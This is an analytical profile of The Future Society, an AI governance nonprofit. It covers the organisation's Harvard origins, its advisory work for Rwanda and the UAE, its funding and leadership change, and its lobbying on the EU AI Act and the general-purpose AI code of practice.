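# The Leadership and Policy Work of The Future Society

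## How The Future Society began and what it did under its founder

The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit that advises governments and international bodies on how to govern artificial intelligence. It is legally based in the United States and works mainly there, in Europe and in international forums. Its executive director, Nicolas Moës, is an economist by training, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës*. He succeeded co-founder Nicolas Miailhe, who led TFS until December 2023.

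TFS is known for the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the rule of law, and for the Global Call for AI Red Lines. TFS writes in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) that it helped present this campaign at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. In Brussels it has lobbied on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its list of publications, *Research and Insights*, covers Europe's computing capacity, AI-enabled weapons in Africa and ways to check whether countries keep to an AI agreement. In November 2026 it published advice to governments on the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which thirty countries and the EU have endorsed.

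### From student club to nonprofit

Nicolas Miailhe, Simon Mueller, Ionuts Lacusta and Hugo Zylberberg started TFS in autumn 2014 as a student club at Harvard Kennedy School. Miailhe had by then spent more than fifteen years in the technology industry, and when he left for Harvard he was regional director for South Asia at Safran Electronics, part of a French aerospace and defence group, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Nicolas Miailhe*. He already had degrees in political science and in defence and geostrategy, and he earned a master's in public administration at Harvard.

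The founders incorporated TFS as a US nonprofit in August 2016. It received tax-exempt status in May 2017, according to its entry in InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's directory of advocacy groups.

Miailhe "incubated" the organisation at Harvard, according to his OECD and Stavros Niarchos Foundation biographies, both titled *Nicolas Miailhe*. In business, an incubator gives a young company office space, coaching and sometimes money. The only visible support TFS got from Harvard was the standing of a campus group, with access to the school's rooms, professors and name.

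In November 2016, TFS and the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center, a research centre on science and international affairs, held a panel at the school's main public forum. The speakers included Edward Felten, then deputy chief technology officer at the White House, David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson business, and Miailhe, who was president of TFS and a senior fellow at the school. The Harvard Crimson (2016), the student newspaper, quoted Miailhe on the plan to use the school "as a vehicle to convene the University". Few two-year-old organisations can get a White House official to speak at their events, and TFS probably could not have done so without its link to Harvard.

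TFS remained associated with the Kennedy School for some time after it incorporated. More than a year later, The Harvard Crimson's *Will You Still Have a Job When the Robots Arrive?* (October 2017) described TFS's AI programme as a Kennedy School student organisation. In February 2018 TFS was still telling journalists that it was "based at" the school, and its Twitter handle was @hksfuture. The student club and the nonprofit seem to have coexisted under one name for a year or two.

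None of this means that Harvard owned or ran TFS, and there is no sign of a formal tie today. On its *Press Room* page, TFS now calls itself an independent nonprofit based in the US and Europe, in a description that does not mention Harvard. Miailhe's personal link to Harvard lasted longer, and in 2020 he was still a senior research associate with its Program on Science, Technology and Society, according to Harvard Alumni Entrepreneurs' *The Future of AI and How You Fit in* (2020). InfluenceWatch is slightly wrong to describe TFS as having started out "as an incubator", because TFS was itself being incubated.

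### The AI Initiative and the online debate

The club originally covered emerging technology in general. It came to specialise in AI through the AI Initiative, a programme launched in 2015 that brought together students, alumni, faculty and people from industry. The initiative's stated mission was to help shape a global policy framework for AI. Much of the early work consisted of events, such as a panel in autumn 2017 on whether robots would take people's jobs. The speakers included the Harvard economist Jason Furman and IBM's Francesca Rossi.

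The largest project of this period was the Global Civic Debate, a seven-month online forum on "governing the rise of AI". It aimed to collect views from the US, China, Europe, Japan and elsewhere and turn them into recommendations for governments. TFS reported more than 2,200 participants and 3,300 proposals in a pitch for a session at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy (*Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018)). These figures don't show whether any government used the results.

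The debate's findings show how TFS thought at the time. In its summary, The Future Society (2019) argued that good governance means pursuing the benefits of AI while limiting the harm, and deciding which rules must be universal and which can vary with local culture. It also noted that emerging economies feel the urgency of development more than rich countries do, a concern that soon led to paid work for TFS.

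### The Dubai roundtables

On February 10, 2018, AI experts from more than 20 countries met in Dubai for the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable, a day-long forum attached to the World Government Summit. Omar bin Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, hosted it. Committees discussed AI in law, transport, health care, energy and finance, and the plan was to draw up a roadmap countries could adopt.

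TFS gave two different accounts of its role in the roundtable. Its press release at the time, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), said that the AI Initiative "was invited to contribute to the organization and deliberations" and put attendance at almost 100. In its pitch to the Internet Governance Forum later that year, TFS said it had "led the organisation" of the roundtable on a commission from the minister, and put attendance at over 100. The accounts could both be true, since a minister may commission an event and leave the organising to someone else. But TFS wrote the press release for an audience that included the host, and the pitch for a selection committee. It is safer to describe TFS as a substantial co-organiser of the UAE's event.

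TFS had close ties to the Emirates. Miailhe also taught at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. The February press release had named Cyrus Hodes as director of the AI Initiative, and the pitch listed him as a government speaker from the Asia-Pacific region. According to TFS, the roundtable produced a report and an action plan for the minister, proposing a "revolving global platform" for AI governance.

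The second roundtable, in February 2019, was much bigger. Marek Havrda, who worked on policy at the AI company GoodAI and chaired one of the subcommittees, reported in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (2019) that it had 250 experts in 14 groups. The topics he listed included explainable AI, geopolitics, AI adoption in developing countries and the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. One of the event's official aims was to be the world's authoritative forum on governing AI.

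Havrda's main takeaway from the roundtable was that experts understood AI's immediate and existential risks better than the risks in between. He also reported support for a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory modelled on the physics centre near Geneva. His own subcommittee discussed taxing companies based on how much of their users' attention they take up. Nothing in his account suggests that a government promised to act on any of these ideas. The roundtable was an excellent way to meet people, though, and the timing helped.

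### The OECD principles and Miailhe's seats

In those same days in February 2019, an expert group known as AIGO was also meeting in Dubai. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had set it up to prepare principles for trustworthy AI. Javier Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, reported to his colleagues on a single trip to AIGO's fourth meeting, the roundtable and the World Government Summit. Three months later the OECD countries adopted the AI Principles, the first AI standards agreed between governments.

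TFS contributed to the principles through Miailhe's membership in AIGO. Its role was limited, since the group had more than fifty members and governments made the final decisions. Because the text was written jointly and doesn't credit individual passages, outsiders can't tell which phrases, if any, came from Miailhe.

He collected other seats over the following years:

- At the OECD, he also joined ONE.AI, a later network of AI experts.
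- At the Global Partnership on AI, a body that a group of governments launched in 2020, he was an appointed expert and co-chaired the committee on climate action and biodiversity.
- At UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, he belonged to a high-level expert group on AI ethics, according to InfluenceWatch, which took its list of his roles from his LinkedIn profile.

He also worked with the World Bank on digital economies and sat on three committees on AI ethics at the IEEE, an engineers' association.

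TFS, a small nonprofit, put much of its leader's time into committees, mostly because they meet early in the policy process. By the time a government consults the public on a text, much of the wording has settled, and a small group's letter is one of many. An expert group works before the first draft is written, when a well-prepared member can offer a paragraph. Members also get to know the officials who run the process. In 2018 TFS's proposed panel for the Internet Governance Forum included Anne Carblanc, a senior OECD official. A seat is also a credential, because a ministry looking for advice on AI policy may find it reassuring that the OECD has already picked the same person.

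Miailhe's biographies list these appointments as his own, and an organisation can't simply pass such a seat on to its next leader. Holding a seat also doesn't prove that anyone listened to him.

### National AI policies: Rwanda, Ghana and Tunisia

TFS's advice to individual countries is better documented. After analysing national AI strategies for a World Bank programme, it started a line of work to help governments write their own, with a focus on poorer countries. It presented this work in a session at the Internet Governance Forum, *National AI Strategies & AI for Sustainable Development* (2020), and argued that developing countries had "more to gain, more to lose" from AI. In 2019, about two thirds of TFS's income came from fees for services to clients.

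TFS's first big assignment was in Rwanda, where the ICT ministry and the utilities regulator engaged it in 2020 to help develop a national strategy. FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ, managed the project. TFS described a package of three documents: an AI policy, ethical guidelines and a practical plan for carrying out the policy. Yolanda Lannquist and Philip Gasaatura presented the work for TFS.

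The drafting drew on workshops, surveys and interviews with more than 120 people. In *The National AI Policy* (2023), Rwanda's ministry names itself and the regulator as the developers, and credits TFS, FAIR Forward and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda with "support". It credits the ethical guidelines to the regulator. TFS helped to draft the package, but the official credits don't show how much of the text it wrote.

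Rwanda's cabinet approved the policy on April 20, 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy* (2023). The policy has 14 recommendations in six priority areas: three "enablers" (skills, computing infrastructure and data), two "accelerators" (the use of AI in government and in business) and one "safeguard" (ethical guidelines).

Most of the policy's measures aim to promote growth, including a national skills programme, a special visa for talented people, tax relief for employers who retrain staff and a feasibility study for a continental AI hub. The more cautious measures are AI ethics officers across government institutions and a yearly public consultation to update the guidelines. A table assigns each task to a lead institution and spreads the work over five financial years, which makes the policy considerably more concrete than anything produced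 in Dubai.

One recommendation was to create a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry to coordinate this work. An AI office did operate there, and in June 2026 the cabinet approved a separate National Artificial Intelligence Agency to take over its responsibilities, iAfrica reported. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, described the agency as building on the 2023 policy. The document TFS worked on therefore stayed in use, though that doesn't make the agency TFS's achievement.

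The policy also urges Rwanda to join the international bodies that shape AI rules, including the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI. Miailhe had a seat at all three. Almost any adviser would have named the same bodies, but his involvement in them shows how the two halves of TFS's work fitted together. TFS could advise a government on what to adopt at home, and it was familiar with the international bodies where that government wanted to be heard.

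Much less is known about TFS's work in Ghana and Tunisia. TFS helped both governments in 2022 with AI policies, ethical guidelines and plans for carrying them out, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites TFS's own annual report. This work looks much like what TFS did for Rwanda. A consultant's annual report is weak evidence of how far either government followed the advice.

### The European rules

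At the Harvard forum in 2016, Miailhe said TFS's mission was to ask how to govern technology, "not regulate" it. By January 2024, a month after he stepped down, TFS was calling on EU governments and the European Parliament to pass the EU AI Act, one of the most extensive technology laws anywhere (*TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act*, 2024). The shift toward supporting regulation had begun under Miailhe, since TFS dates its work with EU policymakers to 2018.

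The **AI Act**, formally Regulation 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for AI in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. It also has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models.

A **general-purpose AI model** is one that can do many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. Makers generally have to document how the model works and publish a summary of the data they trained it on. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risks" to society, its maker must also test it rigorously and protect it against cyberattacks. (EU documents often shorten the term to GPAI, confusingly the same initials as the Global Partnership on AI.)

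The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how makers of these models can meet their duties, which the law states only in broad terms. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

The **AI Office** is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It can ask companies for information and evaluate their models itself. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the EU AI Act.

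## The change from Miailhe to Moës

Nicolas Miailhe stepped down as chief executive in December 2023, the same month EU negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act. After a search, the board announced on March 27, 2024 that Nicolas Moës would be executive director. Moës was already TFS's director of EU AI governance.

It is unclear who ran TFS in the roughly three months between Miailhe and Moës. Its tax return for 2024 lists no acting head. During that time, TFS published its statement in favour of the AI Act on January 30, and on March 11 it had an online meeting about the new AI Office with a member of the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the European Commission. The meeting appears on LobbyFacts, which archives the EU Transparency Register, a public list of organisations that lobby EU institutions.

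Miailhe kept a role at TFS. In July 2024 its page about him still gave his title as "Founder & Chair of the Board", and TFS later listed him as a former chair. The 2024 tax return lists him as president and co-founder, with $19,000 in pay. That is less than two months' pay at his 2023 salary of $150,000, so it may have been a final payment or a fee for helping with the handover. It is unclear when he gave up the chair and who holds it now.

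An executive director answers to the board, so for at least part of 2024 Moës reported to a board headed by his predecessor. Founders of small nonprofits often stay on like this. It keeps their contacts available to the organization, which mattered at TFS because many of its seats on expert groups belonged to Miailhe personally. But it can also make it harder for a new director to change course.

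Moës still seems to be executive director. The Foresight Institute speaker profile *Nick Moës* listed him in that role in August 2026, and there is no sign of a change since then.

### Moës, his staff and the board

Moës has a master's degree in economics from Oxford and used to work at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels, according to *Nick Moës*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He had spent five years in senior posts when he was appointed. An earlier OECD profile lists him as TFS's head of operations and EU AI policy. He also represented Belgium on technical standards committees for AI until 2024.

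Moës's career has been narrower than Miailhe's and closer to the details of legislation. Miailhe came from the aerospace industry and worked through international forums on several continents, while Moës became known for his work on a single law and its accompanying standards. His profiles describe his interest as the impact of general-purpose AI on "geopolitics, the economy, and industry". TFS's register entry of September 2024, the fullest account of its aims early in his tenure, calls for "robust safeguards" so that advanced AI systems are safe and respect fundamental human values.

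TFS's pay and board membership are public because US nonprofits must file a yearly tax return, Form 990. ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*, part of a database by the American news organisation, has the figures from TFS's returns. Moës earned $163,600 in 2024, somewhat more than Miailhe had the year before. The return lists four other senior staff:

- Niki Iliadis, director of global AI governance, earned $127,993. (The return misspells her surname as "Lliadis".) She had managed a cross-party group on AI in the UK Parliament before she joined TFS, according to the OECD's *Niki Iliadis*.
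- Yolanda Lannquist, who had presented TFS's work in Rwanda, held the same title until October 2024 and earned $109,735.
- Bell Arden, operations director, earned $107,300.
- Emily Gillett, director of EU AI governance, earned $105,350. This was Moës's old job.

Yohann Ralle, a former deputy national coordinator for AI in the French government, has since taken over Gillett's post and is in charge of TFS's advice to Europe. He co-led France's national AI strategy, which mobilised more than €1.2 billion in public investment, according to the OECD's *Yohann Ralle*. He had also helped design the UK's first AI strategy and worked for two British regulators on competition in digital markets and payments.

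The board members on the 2024 return were Simon Mueller Stansbury (the treasurer), De Kai (a computer scientist), Eva-Marie Muller-Stuler (a data scientist) and Julien Merceron (a video-game technologist). None of them was paid. Mueller Stansbury appears to be TFS's co-founder Simon Mueller, who was already treasurer in 2019. He and De Kai are the only outside directors on every return from 2019 to 2024. Sarah Pearce left in October 2023, shortly before Miailhe stepped down. Moës is secretary of the board, according to IAPP.

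### From fees to donations

TFS's revenue grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2024, and almost all the growth came from donations and grants. The amounts below are in US dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Fees for services | Fees as share of revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 167,015 | 70,615 | 42.3% | 231,749 | 30,427 |
| 2019 | 469,326 | 313,199 | 66.7% | 511,683 | −11,929 |
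| 2020 | 951,298 | 56,260 | 5.9% | 838,001 | 133,444 |
| 2021 | 755,388 | 119,161 | 15.8% | 725,188 | 156,416 |
| 2022 | 2,090,712 | 201,124 | 9.6% | 1,075,832 | 1,171,296 |
| 2023 | 2,173,381 | 65,000 | 3.0% | 1,193,671 | 2,151,982 |
| 2024 | 3,406,697 | 40,000 | 1.2% | 1,927,009 | 3,630,507 |

TFS moved away from fees under Miailhe. In 2019 it was in effect a small consultancy that lost money and ended the year owing slightly more than it owned. A year later, fees made up only 6% of its income. Part of that drop may be due to accounting, because nonprofits can report a government grant for a project as a contribution on Form 990, and TFS was working on Rwanda's AI policy at the time. Fees recovered to about $200,000 in 2022, when TFS worked in Ghana and Tunisia, then fell again.

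The biggest jump in revenue came before Moës took over. Contributions nearly tripled in 2022, from about $636,000 to $1.87 million. In his first year, the organization changed mostly in scale, with revenue and spending each rising by more than half.

TFS has taken in far more than it spent every year since 2022. At the end of 2024, its net assets would have covered almost two years of spending at that year's rate. Some of that money may not be free to use, since nonprofits often record the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it. Still, TFS could now survive the loss of a large donor for a while, whereas at the end of 2019 it owed more than it owned.

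ProPublica had no 2025 return for TFS as of May 2026. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December can get an extension until the following November, so TFS wasn't necessarily late.

### Five donors

US nonprofits like TFS don't have to make their donors' names public, which makes the EU register the better source on who pays for it. The entry from September 2024 puts TFS's total budget for 2023 at €1,990,992 and names five major contributors:

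- DALHAP Investments Limited gave €750,000.
- The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave €377,000.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave €365,000.
- The Laidir Foundation gave €274,000.
- The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave €155,000.

Together they account for about 96% of the budget, and DALHAP alone for 38%. The entry doesn't identify the owner of DALHAP, so it is unclear who was behind TFS's largest donation. The second-largest came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages many funds for wealthy people, who recommend where their money should go. The public can often learn little from the foundation's name in a register about whose idea a gift was. More than half of TFS's 2023 budget came from these two sources.

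Companies also contribute through the Athens Roundtable. TFS told the register that foundations, law firms, companies and others often sponsor the conference, with packages worth about 1% of its budget each and 10 to 12.5% of its yearly revenue in total. Together with the 96% from the five donors, this exceeds 100%, so either some of the donors' money was sponsorship or the sponsorship percentages describe a typical year instead of 2023.

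With so few donors, TFS has a strong reason to keep each of them happy. Even without an explicit demand, a director who knows that one donor's decision could remove more than a third of the budget may avoid projects that donor would dislike. The Future of Life Institute is a slightly different case because it has its own policy goals in the same field. But donors also look for groups that already agree with them, and the figures can't show whether the funding or the agreement came first. Nothing in the public record shows a donor dictating a position to TFS.

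Under the old model, TFS depended on clients. A ministry that hires a consultant chooses the question and can decline to hire it again, and the consultant may find it hard to criticise a government's AI policy while drafting it. TFS then came to depend on philanthropists instead, who gave it more freedom to take public positions on laws.

TFS answers in the register that it isn't affiliated with any other body, represents no commercial interests, and does "not represent interests of any entity other than The Future Society". These statements describe whom TFS speaks for, but they don't explain how it would handle a disagreement with a major donor. Its reserves probably protect it better than the statements do.

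### From "responsible adoption" to severe risks

TFS has described its purpose in several ways. An old profile on Idealist, a website for nonprofit jobs, says TFS wanted to shape the governance of AI and other emerging technologies "for beneficial impact". A page by the accounting firm EY gives the mission as advancing "the responsible adoption of AI and other emerging technologies", and lists consulting among TFS's services. Both descriptions assume that people should use the technology and focus on how to do it well.

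In 2021 TFS worked for several months with the French bank Société Générale and its 16 African branches on responsible AI in banking. It also studied AI systems for responding to COVID-19. According to an OECD speaker profile of Miailhe, TFS's work in 2022 still centred on three themes: global governance, AI and the rule of law, and "Responsible AI for Development".

Another OECD profile from Miailhe's time says the mission was to "help operationalize the governance" of AI, meaning to turn principles into working rules. By October 2023, while Miailhe was still in charge, TFS had adopted its present wording, to "align artificial intelligence through better governance", which InfluenceWatch took from TFS's website. In AI research, aligning a system means making it pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The word "align" suggests that TFS had moved closer to people who worry about losing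 control of AI.

The Future Society's current aims are much more specific. Its *International AI Governance* starts from the "severe risks" of powerful AI, among which it lists cyberattacks, mass manipulation, loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. TFS wants governments to agree on red lines, uses or behaviours of AI that they would never allow, and to warn one another about AI incidents. It also wants to help governments adopt strict rules for powerful systems, mainly in "middle powers", countries with some influence but less than the US or China. TFS once helped Rwanda plan how to use AI, and it still advises governments, but it now concentrates on keeping the most powerful systems safe.

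The turn to advanced AI began under Miailhe. According to the register entry, TFS was focusing on advanced AI "As of 2023". The entry is from September 2024, when Moës was in charge, so TFS could have backdated the change, but other evidence supports the date. In 2022, TFS published a post called "New year. New TFS." about its "transition and growth". The new mission statement was online by October 2023, and the Future of Life Institute gave its €365,000 that year. Moës was a senior member of staff at the time and may well have argued for the change, but the available documents don't show who did.

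Moës's influence is easier to see in The Future Society's later work. The organisation now says its research is about "security, sovereignty, and geopolitics", where sovereignty means Europe's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies. In spring 2026 it published an analysis of 96 European Commission initiatives on AI, a report on Europe's dependence on others for the most advanced AI, and advice on the EU's planned "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for AI. None of the three themes from 2022 covers this work.

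Some of these interests, however, predate Moës's leadership. TFS's list of past work includes an article on the geopolitics of AI, "The Return of Empires?", and a piece on AI and cybersecurity with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his warnings about uncontrollable AI. Moës has mostly extended a change that was already under way, with much more money.

### Where TFS is based

TFS's register entry of September 2024 lists an address on Boylston Street in Boston for both its head office and its EU office. A more recent Idealist profile also lists it in Boston, and an older one listed it in neighbouring Somerville, though people often describe TFS as based in Paris and Brussels.

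Much of TFS's work is about EU law, and Singapore Conference on AI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025) lists TFS's director under "The Future Society, France". That listing doesn't establish that TFS has an office in France, and TFS's description of itself names no city. TFS is best described as an American nonprofit with a Boston address that does a large part of its work in Europe.

### Miailhe's company

Miailhe went on from TFS to run PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up he co-founded. It evaluates cutting-edge AI models and studies how they work internally. The Org, a website that profiles companies' staff, also mentions red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

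A company like PRISM Eval could benefit from laws that make AI developers test their models, and The Future Society was campaigning for such a law. In a January 2024 statement, it praised the AI Act's testing rules for the most powerful models and welcomed a panel of independent experts that would develop evaluation methods. Miailhe was on the board at the time, although PRISM Eval may not have existed yet.

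By July 2024 Miailhe was both chair of TFS and chief executive of PRISM Eval. TFS was still active on the AI Act that summer, and on June 27 it met Vestager's cabinet again to discuss how the Commission would carry out the law. Its September register entry also mentions memos on Europe's capacity for benchmarking, or testing AI models against common standards. Miailhe's two roles therefore overlapped with TFS's advocacy on the Act, though it isn't clear for how long.

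There is no evidence that Miailhe steered TFS's position to help his company, or that PRISM Eval won any business because of it. TFS had its own reasons to want powerful models tested, as did many people with no financial interest in testing. The usual safeguard is a written conflict-of-interest policy, which typically requires directors to disclose outside interests and stay out of decisions that affect them. It is unclear whether TFS had one. Nonprofits report this on the full Form 990, but ProPublica's summary of TFS's return omits it.

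## Advocacy on the EU AI Act and the code of practice

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI models. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a program for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that could do both jobs had no clear place. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the term "foundation model", a common name for such models, first entered the legal text in June 2023, when the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of these models.

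*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* set out The Future Society's main proposal in September 2023, after two years of research. Moës and his colleague Frank Ryan worked on it.

### Three tiers of duties

TFS wanted a company's duties to grow with the risk its technology posed. It proposed three tiers:

- Generative AI systems, the products that companies build on top of a model, would have the fewest duties. TFS counted more than 400 providers.
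- "Type-I" general-purpose models would have more. About 14 companies made them.
- "Type-II" models, the cutting edge, would have to meet the full list. About ten companies made them, six of which also made Type-I models.

TFS's plan separated models from products to protect small firms. A start-up that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has little control over how that model works, so the plan would not give it the model maker's duties.

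TFS sorted models into tiers by how general their capabilities were, which it thought predicted risk "quite well". Generality is hard to measure, so TFS suggested that regulators use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, as a stand-in until someone found a better measure. Companies already know this figure and can predict it because computing is one of their biggest costs.

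TFS also published memos on a European AI Office, Europe's benchmarking capacity, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test AI with a regulator's help.

### What ended up in the law

The deal that negotiators reached on December 8, 2023 divides general-purpose models into two tiers. All makers of these models must document them and disclose information about them, with some exemptions for open-source models, and must have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by red teaming, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

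The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A company can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic risks.

The law is close to what TFS proposed. It treats models separately from products, gives the most powerful ones extra duties and uses compute to identify them. But its top tier was at first narrower than TFS's, in which TFS had counted about ten companies. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) knew of only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models above the compute threshold. He drew on a TFS study of the Act's costs, called the threshold too high and suggested 10^24 instead. He also thought the duties for all other models were "extremely toothless".

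Like TFS, many others asked for rules on foundation models. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on these models, listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute (one of TFS's funders) among those who had argued for them. Several groups favoured tiered rules, as did Spain, which chaired the negotiations among member states. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the deal to proposals from the Commission and Spain, with elements from Parliament's text and earlier EU laws on digital services and markets.

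The other proposals had mixed results:

- **AI Office.** The Commission created it in January 2024. Future of Life Institute (2023) had included an AI Office in its recommendations the previous July, and RCG, another advocacy group, wanted an independent body. The EU instead put the office inside the Commission.
- **Benchmarking.** The Act tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but sets up no new institution for this. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) had asked for an EU Benchmarking Institute.
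- **Sandboxes.** These were already in the 2021 draft, so TFS could at most influence the details. National authorities must report to the AI Office each year on what they learn from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Ahern (2025) doubts that companies will find them attractive, because taking part neither relaxes the rules nor creates a presumption that a product complies with them.

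TFS's ideas did well, but most of them also had larger or better-placed supporters. Its most distinctive contribution may have been the numbers, which a prominent scholar was using within two days of the deal.

### Should the law regulate models at all?

The rules for AI models nearly made the negotiations fail. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed Spain's proposal for tiered rules and wanted a code of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions, Agence Europe reported.

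The best argument against such rules is that risk depends on how a model is used. Its maker can't foresee everything customers will do with it, and a law that requires the maker to try may impose costs without preventing much harm. Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, later made a similar argument about the draft code of practice, saying companies can't reasonably assess a risk as broad as "harmful manipulation" at the model level.

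Compute is also a crude measure of danger. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute, so a fixed threshold gets out of date. Google (2023) argued that any higher tier should depend on what models can do in tests, with the details worked out in voluntary codes or similar forums.

Hacker defended the rules on economic grounds, arguing that a model's maker can fix a dangerous flaw once, while the companies that build on the model would each have to fix it separately. This argument works best for hazards that come with the model itself, such as a tendency to help with cyberattacks.

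The burden also falls on few companies. In its study, TFS estimated that compliance would cost roughly 1% of development costs for models trained with about 10^24 operations. The estimate warrants some caution because TFS was campaigning for the rules. It also predates the final law and the code of practice, so it can't include the cost of following the code.

TFS makes a strong case for regulating models at the source and a more modest one for compute, which it presented as a temporary measure.

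### Meetings with the Commission

TFS has been in the EU's lobbying register since September 11, 2018. In the entry that LobbyFacts archived in September 2024, it declared four part-time lobbyists, equivalent to two full-time staff. They were the head of TFS, its director of EU AI governance and two less senior employees. None had a pass to the European Parliament.

The entry records three video calls with commissioners' cabinets, their teams of close advisers, in the last weeks before the deal:

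- On October 6, 2023, nine days after publishing its blueprint, TFS spoke with Werner Stengg of Věra Jourová's cabinet.
- On November 23 it spoke with Maurits-Jan Prinz, who worked for Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. Member states met the same day to try to break the deadlock over foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*.
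- On November 30, eight days before the deal, it spoke with Stengg again.

Stengg also took the two meetings in March and June 2024, by which time he was listed under Vestager's cabinet. He therefore took four of TFS's five recorded meetings on the AI Act. This looks more like a working relationship with one well-placed adviser than broad access to the Commission's leadership.

The log shows that TFS could reach senior staff while the most contested part of the law was still undecided, but not who asked for the meetings, what TFS said or whether anyone changed a position as a result. It covers only commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, so TFS could have met lower-ranking Commission officials, members of Parliament or national governments many times without those meetings appearing in it.

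### Drafting the code of practice

The law left a great deal to the code of practice. Thirteen independent experts in four working groups drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025).

TFS named the drafting of the code of practice as one of its lobbying targets. It published an opinion piece on the code in November 2024. After the third draft came out in March 2025, TFS issued *Closing the Gap*, which made five recommendations for improving the draft.

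Critics attacked that draft as either too weak or too burdensome. Küsters warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that, under the influence of big US companies, the code might merely legitimise their existing practices. Fortune (2025) reported that members of Parliament who had helped write the AI Act feared the Commission would weaken it under pressure from those companies and the Trump administration. The industry association CCIA said that even the final code put a "disproportionate burden" on AI companies.

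One of the main disputes was over outside testing. The second draft only sometimes required companies to use external assessors before releasing a model, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Industry representatives had called a general requirement too burdensome, while groups focused on long-term risks still wanted one.

A commentary on Tech Policy Press also criticized the process, saying that leading US companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as the work of independent experts in a "multi-stakeholder process". That description is accurate, and the commentary acknowledged how many people took part, but it doesn't answer the complaint about unequal access.

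The Commission has a legal basis for treating model makers differently. Article 56 of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite them to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may "support" the process. This justifies a special role for the companies, but it hardly justifies showing them a text that other participants can't see. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggested a public report on the drafting that would cover which meetings should be open and how to deal with corporate lobbying.

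The final code came out on July 10, 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, whose makers must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If the risk is unacceptable, the makers must restrict the model or hold it back until they have added safeguards and assessed it again.

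TFS staff have since given the code a mixed review. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), whose first two authors work at TFS, found that the code demands extensive protection against misuse, a subject the Act itself covers only lightly.

TFS has also criticised the code for requiring companies to meet the "state of the art" in testing and risk modelling without explaining who decides what that is. If it means whatever the leading companies do, they set their own standard. TFS's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of a memo written with an Oxford University group, proposes that outside experts should also be able to establish a new state of the art. A safety measure would have to be feasible, worth its cost and open to independent checking. The AI Office would then decide whether it qualifies and, if so, list it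 in a register.

This would make it harder for companies to grade their own work. Their obligations could also change whenever the register did, which is likely to worry firms that already find the code unclear.

### Standards committees

Technical standards serve a similar purpose for high-risk AI systems. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers, so the people who write the standards have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

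Moës was a Belgian representative on two of the committees, according to his older OECD profile. One was SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards organisation ISO. The other was JTC 21, the committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that is writing the standards for the AI Act. He stopped representing Belgium in standards work in 2024, before JTC 21 had finished. His seats gave TFS a view of the process, but we can't tell from them which passages he changed, if any.

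### AI agents

Since 2025, TFS has also looked at how the Act applies to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. In June 2025 it published *Ahead of the Curve*, by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet. (A news article, Werner (2025), in *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*, credited it to a different think tank.)

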